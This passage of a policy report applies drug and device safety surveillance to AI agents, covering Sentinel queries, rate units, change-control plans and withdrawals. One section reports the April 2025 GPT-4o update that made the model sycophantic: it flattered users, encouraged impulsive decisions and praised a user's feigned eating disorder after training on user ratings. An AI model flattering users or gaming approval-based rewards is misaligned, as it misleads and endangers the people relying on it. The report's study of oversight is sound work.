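Pharmacies had filled 106.7 million prescriptions, or, judging by the results, about 7.3 million person-years of use. The two trials gave relative risks of 5 for high doses, which made up 18% of prescriptions, and 2 for the rest. These figures produced an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. The estimate depends heavily on the relative risks. Graham and colleagues' own study found lower ones, 3.0 and 1.23, when it compared people taking rofecoxib with people who had stopped taking such painkillers, and the same calculation then gives roughly 31,000 to 49,000 extra cases. Neither calculation used spontaneous reports.

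*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) examined how soon British family doctors' records could have revealed the drug's harm. The study first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar rofecoxib users who hadn't. In this comparison, the link became statistically clear after three years of sales. The study then compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, which removes the effect of fixed differences between patients, such as sex. With this method, the link became clear after two years of sales.

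Over the whole period, however, the estimated extra risk was 18% with the first method and 83% with the second. The second figure may be too high because use of rofecoxib was growing, so a patient was more likely to be taking it in a later period whether or not it did any harm. Researchers could probably have established from the records that there was a problem well before they could tell how large it was.

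### Sentinel

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to build a system for active surveillance, which means searching the records of a defined population for harms instead of waiting for reports. The result, Sentinel, has been fully operational since 2016, when it covered at least 100 million people. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains that insurers and health-care organisations keep their own records, which the agency cannot access directly. The agency sends these organisations its questions as a computer program.

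For the migraine tablet, a query might go like this:

1. Define exposure. A person becomes a new user on the day she first fills a prescription for the tablet, if her insurer has no record of one in the previous year.
2. Define the outcome, here a hospital admission with a code for acute liver injury within 90 days. Analysts need to know how reliable the code is. In studies of heart attack codes, for instance, 92% to 95% of the coded admissions were real heart attacks.
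3. Choose a comparison group. People starting another migraine drug are a better choice than people taking nothing, because they also have migraines and also see doctors.
4. Run the program at each data holder. This works because the holders have already converted their records to one format. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes checks for missing data, for contradictions and for unexplained changes since the last update.
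5. Pool the results. Each holder returns counts without names, and analysts combine them.

Suppose three insurers take part, each with equal numbers of people on the tablet and on the other drug.

| Insurer | People on each drug | Liver injuries, tablet | Liver injuries, other drug | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 15 | 3 | 5 (1.4 to 17) |
| B | 30,000 | 7 | 1 | 7 (0.9 to 57) |
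| C | 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 (0.3 to 29) |
| All | 100,000 | 25 | 5 | 5 (1.9 to 13) |

Insurers B and C couldn't have reached a conclusion alone. The pooled figures show 20 extra injuries per 100,000 users, or one in 5,000, a frequency that no one could have calculated from the twelve doctors' forms.

Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA assessed 579 safety concerns to see whether Sentinel's main analysis system could examine them, and decided that it couldn't for 333, mostly because of gaps in insurance claims data. By September 2025, the FDA had completed 87 of the 119 drug studies it had publicly disclosed. Twenty-seven of those completed studies indicated that the FDA needed to take no further action, and 10 contributed to label changes.

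Other methods fill some of the gaps. A registry records everyone with a particular disease, treatment or implant, and Sentinel can link its data to cancer and death registries. Regulators can also have a company follow every early user of a new drug, as Japan does for some medicines, so that the first few thousand patients form a group of known size.

### Checking a rate every week

Vaccines need faster answers because millions of people may receive one within weeks. American vaccine researchers use a sequential test, which compares the number of harmful events so far, c, with the number they would expect from the background rate, m. If events occur independently and the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly c is e^(−λ) λ^c / c!, the Poisson distribution. The test divides this probability at the best-fitting value, λ = c, by the probability at the background value, λ = m.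 The c! cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

LLR = c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

When the observed count, c, is no larger than the expected count, m, the researchers set the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) to 0. For 10 events against an expected 4, the LLR is 10 × ln 2.5 − 6, or about 3.2. Raising e to that power gives about 24, so ten events are about 24 times as probable if the true expected number is 10 as if it is 4.

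For a single check, an LLR threshold of about 1.4 would keep the risk of a false alarm near 5%. With ten evenly spaced checks at that threshold, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The vaccine test therefore uses one higher threshold for the whole monitoring period. If the researchers plan to continue until they would expect ten events, the threshold is about 3.5, so 10 events against 4 expected falls just short. An eleventh event while the expected count was still 4 would raise the LLR to 4.1 and set off the alarm.

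The result also depends on an accurate m. If the expected number is really 5 instead of 4, ten events give an LLR of only 1.9. The accounting service could run this test on each new version of its invoice agent, but only if it knew how many wrong demands to expect.

### What agent logs leave out

AI developers can count uses better than drug regulators can. A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected her tablets, but not that she took them. A developer that hosts its own model can log every request, although the log seldom shows what happened afterwards.

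Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates both points. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending an email. The company's own model, Claude, used the context to classify 0.8% of the calls (about 8,000) as irreversible and 73% as having some human involvement, though the company warns that Claude tends to overestimate human involvement.

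These figures describe exposure to risk, not harm. To calculate a rate of harm, Anthropic would need to know how many of the 8,000 irreversible actions were mistakes, and it has no record of that. It can't tell whether the financial trades Claude orders take place, and it suspects many apparent data thefts were security tests. It also can't reliably link separate calls into one task. If an agent checks a bank statement and then sends a final demand, the sample may contain only the second call.

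Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own programming agent, Claude Code, and see when users interrupt it. A rise in interruptions could mean a change in how users supervise the agent rather than more mistakes. New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, but experienced users also let the agent work without approving each step, so they have more occasion to step in later.

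Outsiders have to rely on cruder figures. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and uses downloads to estimate their popularity. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that can change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of published packages that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months.

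Download counts can help a financial regulator decide where to look, but they measure installations rather than use. One installation might lead to a million payments or none. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of 19,388 packages, and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. Downloads of general-purpose tools are even less informative, since an agent can use a web browser to read the news or file a tax return.

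| Source | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance records | Prescriptions and later diagnoses | Whether the patient took the drug |
| Claude Code sessions | Whole sessions, including interruptions | Whether the finished code later caused harm |
| Anthropic's public interface | Single actions by customers' agents | Which actions belong together; what they led to |
| Public tool downloads | Installations | Whether any agent used the tool |

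An insurer can connect a prescription to a hospital admission because it pays for both. For the invoice agent, the developer has records of the model's actions, the accounting service has the letters and payments, and the collection agency has the disputes. To count the final demands that recipients disputed within 60 days, a query would have to combine these records, perhaps by run number.

Without such links, the service could check a random sample by hand. But if one letter in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 2,000 will contain only about two mistakes. The service would do better to check a larger share of the final demands, where mistakes do the most damage, and adjust for this when calculating the overall rate.

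### Errors per what, and compared with what

The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the accounting service replaces its invoice agent with a faster version, and the same 1,000 firms give it twice as many invoices. Wrong demands rise from 100 to 160 a month, which is 60% more per firm but 20% fewer per invoice.

| Unit | Old version | New version | Wrong demands per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
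| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up 60% |
| Invoices | 100,000 | 200,000 | Down 20% |
| Actions | 2 million | 8 million | Down 60% |
| Hours of running time | 5,000 | 4,000 | Doubled |

A firm deciding between the agent and a clerk should look at the rate per invoice, because the invoices need chasing either way. The rate per firm is better for judging the total burden, which has grown. Actions are the easiest to count from a log but probably the most misleading unit, because an agent appears safer if it reads every file three times. The rate per hour depends on the model's speed, and Anthropic has sold a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. None of these units counts the people who receive the letters. The relevant figure for the plumber's customer is the chance of getting a final demand after paying.

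The unit of counting also affects sampling. Anthropic sampled tool calls, so a programming job with 300 file edits was 300 times as likely to be the source of any given sampled call as a job with one email. Anthropic has since analysed Claude Code by session and by person, using about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people.

Drug researchers make mistakes with units as well. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiply 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the polyp trial. But the trial followed its patients for about two and a half years on average, and many users must have taken the drug for far less than that. Counting person-years instead of users would have avoided this problem.

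A rate also needs a baseline. The new agent's 0.8 wrong demands per 1,000 invoices may be better or worse than a clerk's record, but few firms count their clerks' mistakes. If the agent's errors are easier to find, because they are in a log, the agent will look worse than it is compared with the clerks.

Agents and people may also get different work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. An analyst comparing supervised with unsupervised agents might therefore blame a lack of supervision for failures caused by harder tasks. Patient groups in the Kaiser study also differed, as those on celecoxib already had more heart disease than those on rofecoxib. Adjusting for this and other differences raised rofecoxib's odds ratio from 1.3 to 1.6.

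An older version of the agent is a more convenient comparison, because the service can assign invoices to the two versions at random. Drug regulators can rarely arrange such a trial once a product is on sale. But VIGOR shows the risk of comparing only two products. If the new version makes five times as many mistakes as the old one, the old one may simply make unusually few. The comparison also won't reveal a fault that both versions share. Randomly assigning some invoices to clerks as well would help with both problems.

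### Who may query the logs

Anthropic published its figures voluntarily and chose which questions to ask. To protect privacy, it left out groups of actions that only a few customers perform. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the figures would omit a new kind of harm that had reached only two firms.

A regulator could use Sentinel's approach to answer its own questions about AI agents without taking possession of the logs. Each developer and large deployer would convert its records to a shared format, run the regulator's program and return only totals. They would first have to agree on what counts as a task and as a wrong action, which is harder than agreeing on what counts as a prescription.

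Sentinel serves the FDA and its contractors, and companies, universities and non-profit groups can submit questions through a separate programme. It has no way to support collaborations that independent researchers propose, but it publishes its software and many of its results, so outsiders can check its methods. A system for monitoring AI agents should publish this information too, because the developers running the queries would have a stake in the answers.

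Governments could begin by requesting less data. Stein and colleagues suggest figures such as the number of users and the volume of use by industry, though companies may consider these commercially sensitive. Even simple totals would help outsiders interpret complaints. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, which found that posts about using it for therapy or companionship became more common after the release of the GPT-4o model in May 2024. Without usage data, nobody could tell from the posts how common such use was.

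For open-weight models, the queries would have to go to whoever runs the copies. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company hosting such a model receives usage data, much as a developer does for its own models. When people run a model on their own computers, any records that exist are scattered across those computers. Estimates for agents run this way would have to come from surveys, or from the banks, websites and other businesses that deal with the agents.

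## Products whose software changes after release

Regulators can combine liver injuries from different years into one rate because the migraine tablet's molecule stays the same. The invoice agent, however, might change several times in a month. Its developer can retrain the model, and the accounting service can rewrite the instructions, connect a new tool or let the agent send letters that a person used to approve.

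Medical devices are a closer precedent for AI agents than drugs are, because manufacturers have always modified devices and many now run on software. Device law therefore specifies which changes manufacturers must submit to a regulator before releasing them.

### When a modified device needs new clearance

Most devices that the FDA authorises reach the American market through the 510(k) process. The FDA clears a new device after the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", an earlier device already legally on sale. High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, which is more demanding.

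The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the rules for changing a device after it has been cleared or approved. A cleared device needs new clearance if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. Any change that affects the safety or effectiveness of an approved device normally needs the FDA's agreement. The manufacturer first judges which rule applies to a change, and it only has to keep a record of smaller changes to a cleared device.

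Under such a rule, letting the invoice agent send final demands without a person's approval would need a new review, but correcting a spelling mistake in a reminder would not. Switching the agent to a new model is harder to classify, because its purpose stays the same but any of its decisions might change.

Clearance by similarity spares manufacturers from repeating trials after every small improvement. But a device can closely resemble its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, and still be unsafe. The best-known example is a hip implant in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that these implants reached patients without clinical trials, although the FDA classed them as high-risk. Patients often needed repeat surgery, at a rate at least four times that of patients with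 traditional hips, and the implants could release chromium into the blood.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, by Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, identifies 95 different devices as predicates for one such implant, DePuy's ASR. Many had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because of poor results. A device recalled by its maker can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA ordered its removal or a court found that the maker had misrepresented it.

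Agents could go wrong in a similar way if developers compared each version only with the one before. Suppose the accounting service accepts any update that makes at most 10% more mistakes than the current version. After twelve such updates, the agent could be making about 3.1 times as many mistakes as the original (1.1¹²). Also comparing each version with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

### Change plans agreed in advance

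An AI device may need retraining often, and a new application each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
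- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

For example, a plan for software that checks photographs of moles might let the manufacturer retrain it on photographs from a new camera and release the new version if it misses no more cancers than the original on a fixed set of photographs. If it misses more, the plan doesn't allow its release, and releasing it anyway would generally break the law. The FDA could then seize the device or seek an injunction.

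The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan and describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that a plan should contain only a limited number of specific modifications. A company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. This rule stops unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for the next device, though it wouldn't have prevented the hip problem, because the FDA had cleared those predicates.

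The FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025. According to Carvalho and colleagues (2025), only 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices authorised by the end of 2024 had such a plan. That is too few to show whether the plans keep patients safe.

### Reports and recalls of AI-enabled devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the FDA's ordinary monitoring works for AI. It analyses 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023, using a dataset of 823 AI-enabled devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their own table contradicts this, since even the four product types with the most reports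 add up to only 82%.

Raw counts like these don't show that either product is worse than the others. Many reports don't concern the AI. Both reported deaths were apparently unrelated to the device, and one faulty glucose reading came from an expired test strip.

Every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. Location matters particularly for AI because the same software can perform differently at different hospitals.

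Reports also miss errors that appear only across many patients. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, and only 30 have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because an 80% chance means one patient in five should be healthy. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on major changes to training data and conditions of use. They haven't tested this, but a regulator would at least know when to expect a change in performance.

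*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched devices to the FDA's recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also looked for earlier warnings in FDA reports and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

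| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Link with clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

The share of recalls in the first year was about twice that for all 510(k) devices. Both studies suggest that devices with weak evidence are more likely to be recalled, but neither shows that the missing evidence causes the recalls. In Ren and colleagues' full model, the estimate for missing clinical-study information was also compatible with no effect.

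Manufacturers recalled 21 of the 77 devices that had an earlier report or notice (27%), compared with 22 of the 826 that had none (3%). But those 22 were just over half of all the recalled devices, and a regulator that relied only on reports and notices would have had no warning about them.

Lee and colleagues counted a software update only if the manufacturer had labelled it a recall. A company that quietly fixes a dangerous fault through a routine update therefore looks safer in such a study than one that announces a recall. This would be a serious gap in any study of agents, since developers can fix most faults this way.

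To help fill these gaps, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a cleared device, but only in certain cases, such as when a failure would probably cause serious harm, when many children will use the device, or when it stays in the body for more than a year. The FDA ordered such studies of metal-on-metal hips in 2011, after surgeons had been implanting them for years. A program that gradually gets worse at sorting scans may not meet any of the criteria. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes concentrating extra surveillance on AI devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause significant harm. For agents, that would probably mean starting with those that can send messages, make payments or delete files without approval.

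Britain is considering broader changes. A national commission on AI in health care, which advises the MHRA, asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026. It received 761 responses, and 73% of respondents thought the current rules were not enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). About 65% wanted more post-market surveillance. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't represent the public or the profession.

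The commission published its recommendations in September. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and to gain fuller authorisation based on their record in use. It also recommends continuous monitoring, a public way to look up incidents for each device, and stronger enforcement. The government has promised a formal response to these proposals.

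### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ordinary AI products can change much faster than medical devices. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it "sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the episode, which the programmer Willison (2025) compares to a good report on a computer outage.

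| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Weekend of 26–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback; late on Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

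The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI had also begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, the new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the test and trial results. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured the model partly by users' ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both the training and the trial.

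Users exposed the problem within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement. ChatGPT praised the person's hunger. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had to work out that something had changed.

OpenAI reversed the update about five days after the release began, far faster than any company could retrieve a drug from patients' homes. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a few days exposed a very large number of people. Restoring the old model also couldn't undo a decision that someone had made on bad advice. Anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation, but if an update made the invoice agent more likely to confuse customers with the same surname, it might take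 months for anyone to notice.

OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. The first promise would have made the most difference here, because the update would have passed a change plan that included only the existing tests.

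### What a change plan for an agent would contain

The closest attempt to write such a plan comes from a workshop that the MHRA held in February 2026. One of its three cases was a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes for doctors. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' opinions, which are not official policy. They thought a plan could cover small changes to the instructions and workflow, but usually not a switch to a different version of the underlying model or any change that increased the device's risk class. They also thought a plan shouldn't permit changes whose effects nobody can monitor.

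The accounting service could apply these ideas to its invoice agent roughly as follows.

| Change | Permission | Tests and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a reminder | Covered by the plan | Rerun on past invoices; compare complaints before and after |
| New method of matching payments to customers | Covered by the plan | The same, plus test cases with shared surnames and late payments |
| New version of the model | Short outside review | All tests, then two weeks with 5% of firms |
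| Final demands without human approval | Full review | All tests, then a trial in which a person checks every demand after it goes out |
| Power to move money | Full review | New tests, because the old ones don't cover payments |

Requiring only a short review for new models is more lenient than the workshop's view. Developers release models so often that a full review each time might leave deployers using old versions with known faults. But skipping the review altogether would be reckless, because replacing the model can change every part of the agent's behaviour.

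The plan should also set conditions for reversal. For instance, the service could go back to the previous version if disputed demands doubled in a week or if the agent contacted anyone outside the firm's customer list. This is possible only if the developer keeps the previous version available. Going back to no agent at all may be harder, since a firm might no longer employ anyone who knows how to chase invoices. The workshop's participants raised the same concern about hospitals. Reversal doesn't recall letters already sent, so the plan should say who will contact the recipients.

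Users' behaviour also needs monitoring. The participants worried that doctors would check summaries less carefully as they came to trust the tool, and suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each one. If the plumber spent a minute reading each letter before approving it in January but only three seconds in June, human approval would have become a much weaker safeguard, even if the software had not changed.

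Some changes are outside the developer's control. The accounting service can connect the model to a collection agency, and the plumber can give it access to his email. If a bank rearranges its statements, the agent may misread them even though nobody has changed the agent. A change plan covers only the product itself, so the workshop's participants would leave changes in the product's surroundings to general monitoring or local management.

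The developer can change the model without asking the service that uses it, so two linked plans seem necessary. The developer would give notice of each new version and keep the old one running for a fixed period. The service would list its agent's tools and permissions and repeat its tests whenever the tools, permissions or model changed. Contracts could make both plans binding. The UK commission recommends something similar for hospitals and manufacturers, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

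A deployer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model will know about any change to the model, but can't have it repaired remotely.

### Fast repairs and comparable data

Frequent updates give each version less time to build up a record. Suppose the service wants to know whether a new version makes twice as many mistakes as the old one, whose rate it knows well. It monitors the new version over as many invoices as the old one would take, on average, to make nine mistakes, and raises an alarm if the new one makes 15 or more. The chance of an alarm is about 4% if the rate hasn't changed and about 79% if it has doubled. At 200,000 invoices a month, the waiting time varies greatly between harms.

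| Harm | Known cases per 100,000 invoices | Invoices needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong demands, if staff check every letter | 80 | 11,000 | 2 days |
| Wrong demands, if only 6% of recipients complain | 4.8 | 190,000 | 4 weeks |
| A rarer harm, if staff find every case | 1 | 900,000 | 4½ months |

If the service updates its agent every week and relies on complaints, it will replace each version long before it can detect even a doubling of mistakes. Even if it updates monthly, it will replace each version before it can detect a doubling of the rarer harm.

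Slower updates also cause harm. At 80 mistakes per 100,000 invoices, the agent sends 160 wrong demands a month. If a repair would prevent half of them, delaying it for four weeks to collect cleaner data would mean about 75 more people receive wrong demands. Such a delay is hard to justify when the fault is known and the repair has been tested.

The service could, however, release repairs immediately and save new features for a few scheduled releases a year. It should also release unrelated changes separately, because combining them made it harder for OpenAI to tell what had gone wrong with GPT-4o. Unless the old version has a dangerous fault, the service could keep 5% of invoices on it for six months. That would produce about 48 wrong demands, enough for a rough comparison with each newer version over the same period. The firms in that 5% would have to wait for improvements, so the service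 should ask for their consent.

Late complaints can also be attributed to the wrong version. Suppose version 4 of the agent mistakenly sends the plumber's customer a final demand in March, and she complains in June, after the bank has refused her loan. By then the service is running version 7. If staff file the complaint under the date it arrived, version 7 will look worse than it is and version 4 better. The service might then go back to version 4, which made the mistake.

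## Warnings, restrictions and withdrawals

Going back to an older version is only one way to respond to a fault. Drug regulators usually start with a mild response, such as a new line on the label. They rarely withdraw a drug, partly because that also takes it away from the people it helps.

### From a label change to a withdrawal

| Response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label change | The company adds a harm, a dose limit or a group at risk | Liver injury from the migraine tablet |
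| Letter to doctors | The company writes to doctors about a new risk | Mirabegron, a bladder drug |
| Boxed warning | The label carries a prominent warning in a black border | Montelukast, an asthma drug, in 2020 |
| Restricted distribution | Doctors, pharmacies and patients must meet set conditions | Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects |
| Suspension | Sales stop, but may resume | Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, in Europe in 2010 |
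| Withdrawal | Sales end | Rofecoxib in 2004 |

In the United States, the FDA can require a label change without proof that the drug caused harm. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* explains that a company must add a warning as soon as plausible information links its drug to a significant risk. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees. If they can't agree, the FDA can order the change, and the company can appeal.

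A company has stronger rights when the FDA wants to withdraw a drug's approval, because it can demand a hearing first. If the drug is an imminent hazard, the US health secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Companies often withdraw drugs voluntarily, as Merck did with rofecoxib. In the EU, the drug-safety committee makes a recommendation, and the European Commission makes the binding decision on drugs it has authorised for the whole EU. The company can challenge that decision in court.

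### How often regulators act, and how late

Serious warnings after approval are common. Downing and colleagues studied 222 FDA-approved drugs and found that 32% had a boxed warning, a public safety communication or a withdrawal over a median of 11.7 years (summarised in Healio, 2017). The study counted 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications but only three withdrawals. The first of these events came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

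*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, had a later safety action. This rate is not directly comparable with the one Downing and colleagues reported, because it includes ordinary new warnings on the label, which they left out. Under their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify.

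Withdrawals usually come much later. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched for every prescription medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn up to 2013 because of adverse reactions.

| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Those launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
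| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(Medians of separate intervals don't add up to the median of the whole.)

The newer medicines look better partly because the study misses their slowest withdrawals. It could include a medicine launched in 2000 only if it was withdrawn within about 13 years. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that an earlier first report didn't lead to a faster decision afterwards. Better detection of agents' faults might therefore do little good unless someone also has a duty to decide how to respond.

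Regulators and companies often acted on weak evidence. For 71% of the 462 medicines, case reports were the best evidence available before the first withdrawal. That share fell from 85% of medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last group contains only 26 medicines. Countries also disagreed about which medicines to withdraw. Only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in only one country each.

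### Whether warnings change what doctors prescribe

*Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) examined the insurance records of roughly 600,000 to 750,000 Americans with asthma each month. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning that montelukast might cause depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. The number of patients starting the drug immediately fell by nearly 30%, from 5.8 to about 4.1 per 1,000 a month. But the share of patients taking it fell by only about 5% in more than two years.

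The warning coincided with COVID-19, which disrupted all medical care. But use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the fall. Many existing users may have had good reasons to continue, because the drug was helping them and they had noticed no side effects. Others may never have heard about the warning.

Results for other drugs vary. Shanmugam and colleagues cite studies in which prescribing fell after boxed warnings on some antidepressants but didn't measurably change after one on bupropion. One warning about a group of antibiotics reduced their use, but a later warning about them did not. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, which examined the letter about mirabegron, notes that many studies only compare prescribing before and after a warning. In such studies, a decline that had already begun can be mistaken for an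 effect of the warning. Studies with better designs tend to show smaller or mixed effects.

A warning can also do harm. The FDA warned that varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, might cause psychiatric problems. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that varenicline use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase in serious psychiatric harm. Some people who avoided the drug in the meantime presumably kept smoking, though nobody can count them reliably.

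If firms respond as asthma patients did, a warning about the invoice agent would deter new customers, but most existing customers would keep using it as before. The accounting service would protect more people by changing the agent's settings for everyone.

### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, shows how hard it is to choose a response when the evidence conflicts. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials in 2007 and found that the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high for people taking the drug. The 95% interval ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the drug might have barely raised the odds or nearly doubled them. An FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk to the heart.

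In 2000, European regulators had asked for a long-term trial of rosiglitazone, called RECORD. Its results, published in 2009, showed no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs. But doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, which could have biased the results. In 2010 the EU suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted it.

The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the RECORD data. The institute confirmed the original result, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In November 2013 the FDA lifted some of the restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency as saying that RECORD did "not confirm the signal" from 2007. The FDA ended the rest of the programme in December 2015 (FDA, 2015).

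Later work reopened the question of rosiglitazone's cardiovascular risk, which had looked like a false alarm. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) used records of individual patients, which the earlier combined analyses had lacked. *Look at Avandia Data Shows Stronger Link to Heart Problems* (Caffrey, 2020) reports that, in those records, the combined risk of heart attack, heart failure and death was 33% higher with rosiglitazone. The clearest increase was in heart failure. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* notes that the evidence on heart attacks varied and that the estimates shrank when the researchers added trials with only summary data.

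The restriction on rosiglitazone probably harmed patients less than the varenicline warning did. Use of rosiglitazone had already dropped sharply after the 2007 analysis, and people with diabetes could take other drugs. Some patients who were doing well on it still had to switch, perhaps for no benefit. The harm from a mistaken restriction depends mainly on what people use instead. Firms that lost their invoice agent, for example, might turn to a clerk or to a worse agent.

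Regulators could have reduced the uncertainty sooner by getting the patient-level data in 2007. So when a regulator restricts an AI agent on weak evidence, it should also set a date for reviewing the restriction and order the developer to hand over the relevant logs.

### How experience changes a label

Evidence from use after approval can change almost any part of a drug's label, not only the list of side effects. If later reports show that most of the migraine tablet's liver injuries occur in people who drink heavily, the label would name them as a group at risk. If the tablet proves dangerous alongside an antibiotic, the label would list the interaction. Doctors may also prescribe a drug for unapproved uses. If they start giving the tablet to children and reports of harm follow, the label can warn against that use.

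Regulators can also narrow the approved uses. The 2020 warning on montelukast advised doctors to give it for hay fever only when other treatments had failed. In November 2007, Health Canada announced that rosiglitazone was no longer approved as a patient's only diabetes drug, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

The summary that Balendran and colleagues propose for each medical AI system would also list the groups for which there is no reliable information. A label for the invoice agent might look like this (the figures here are invented).

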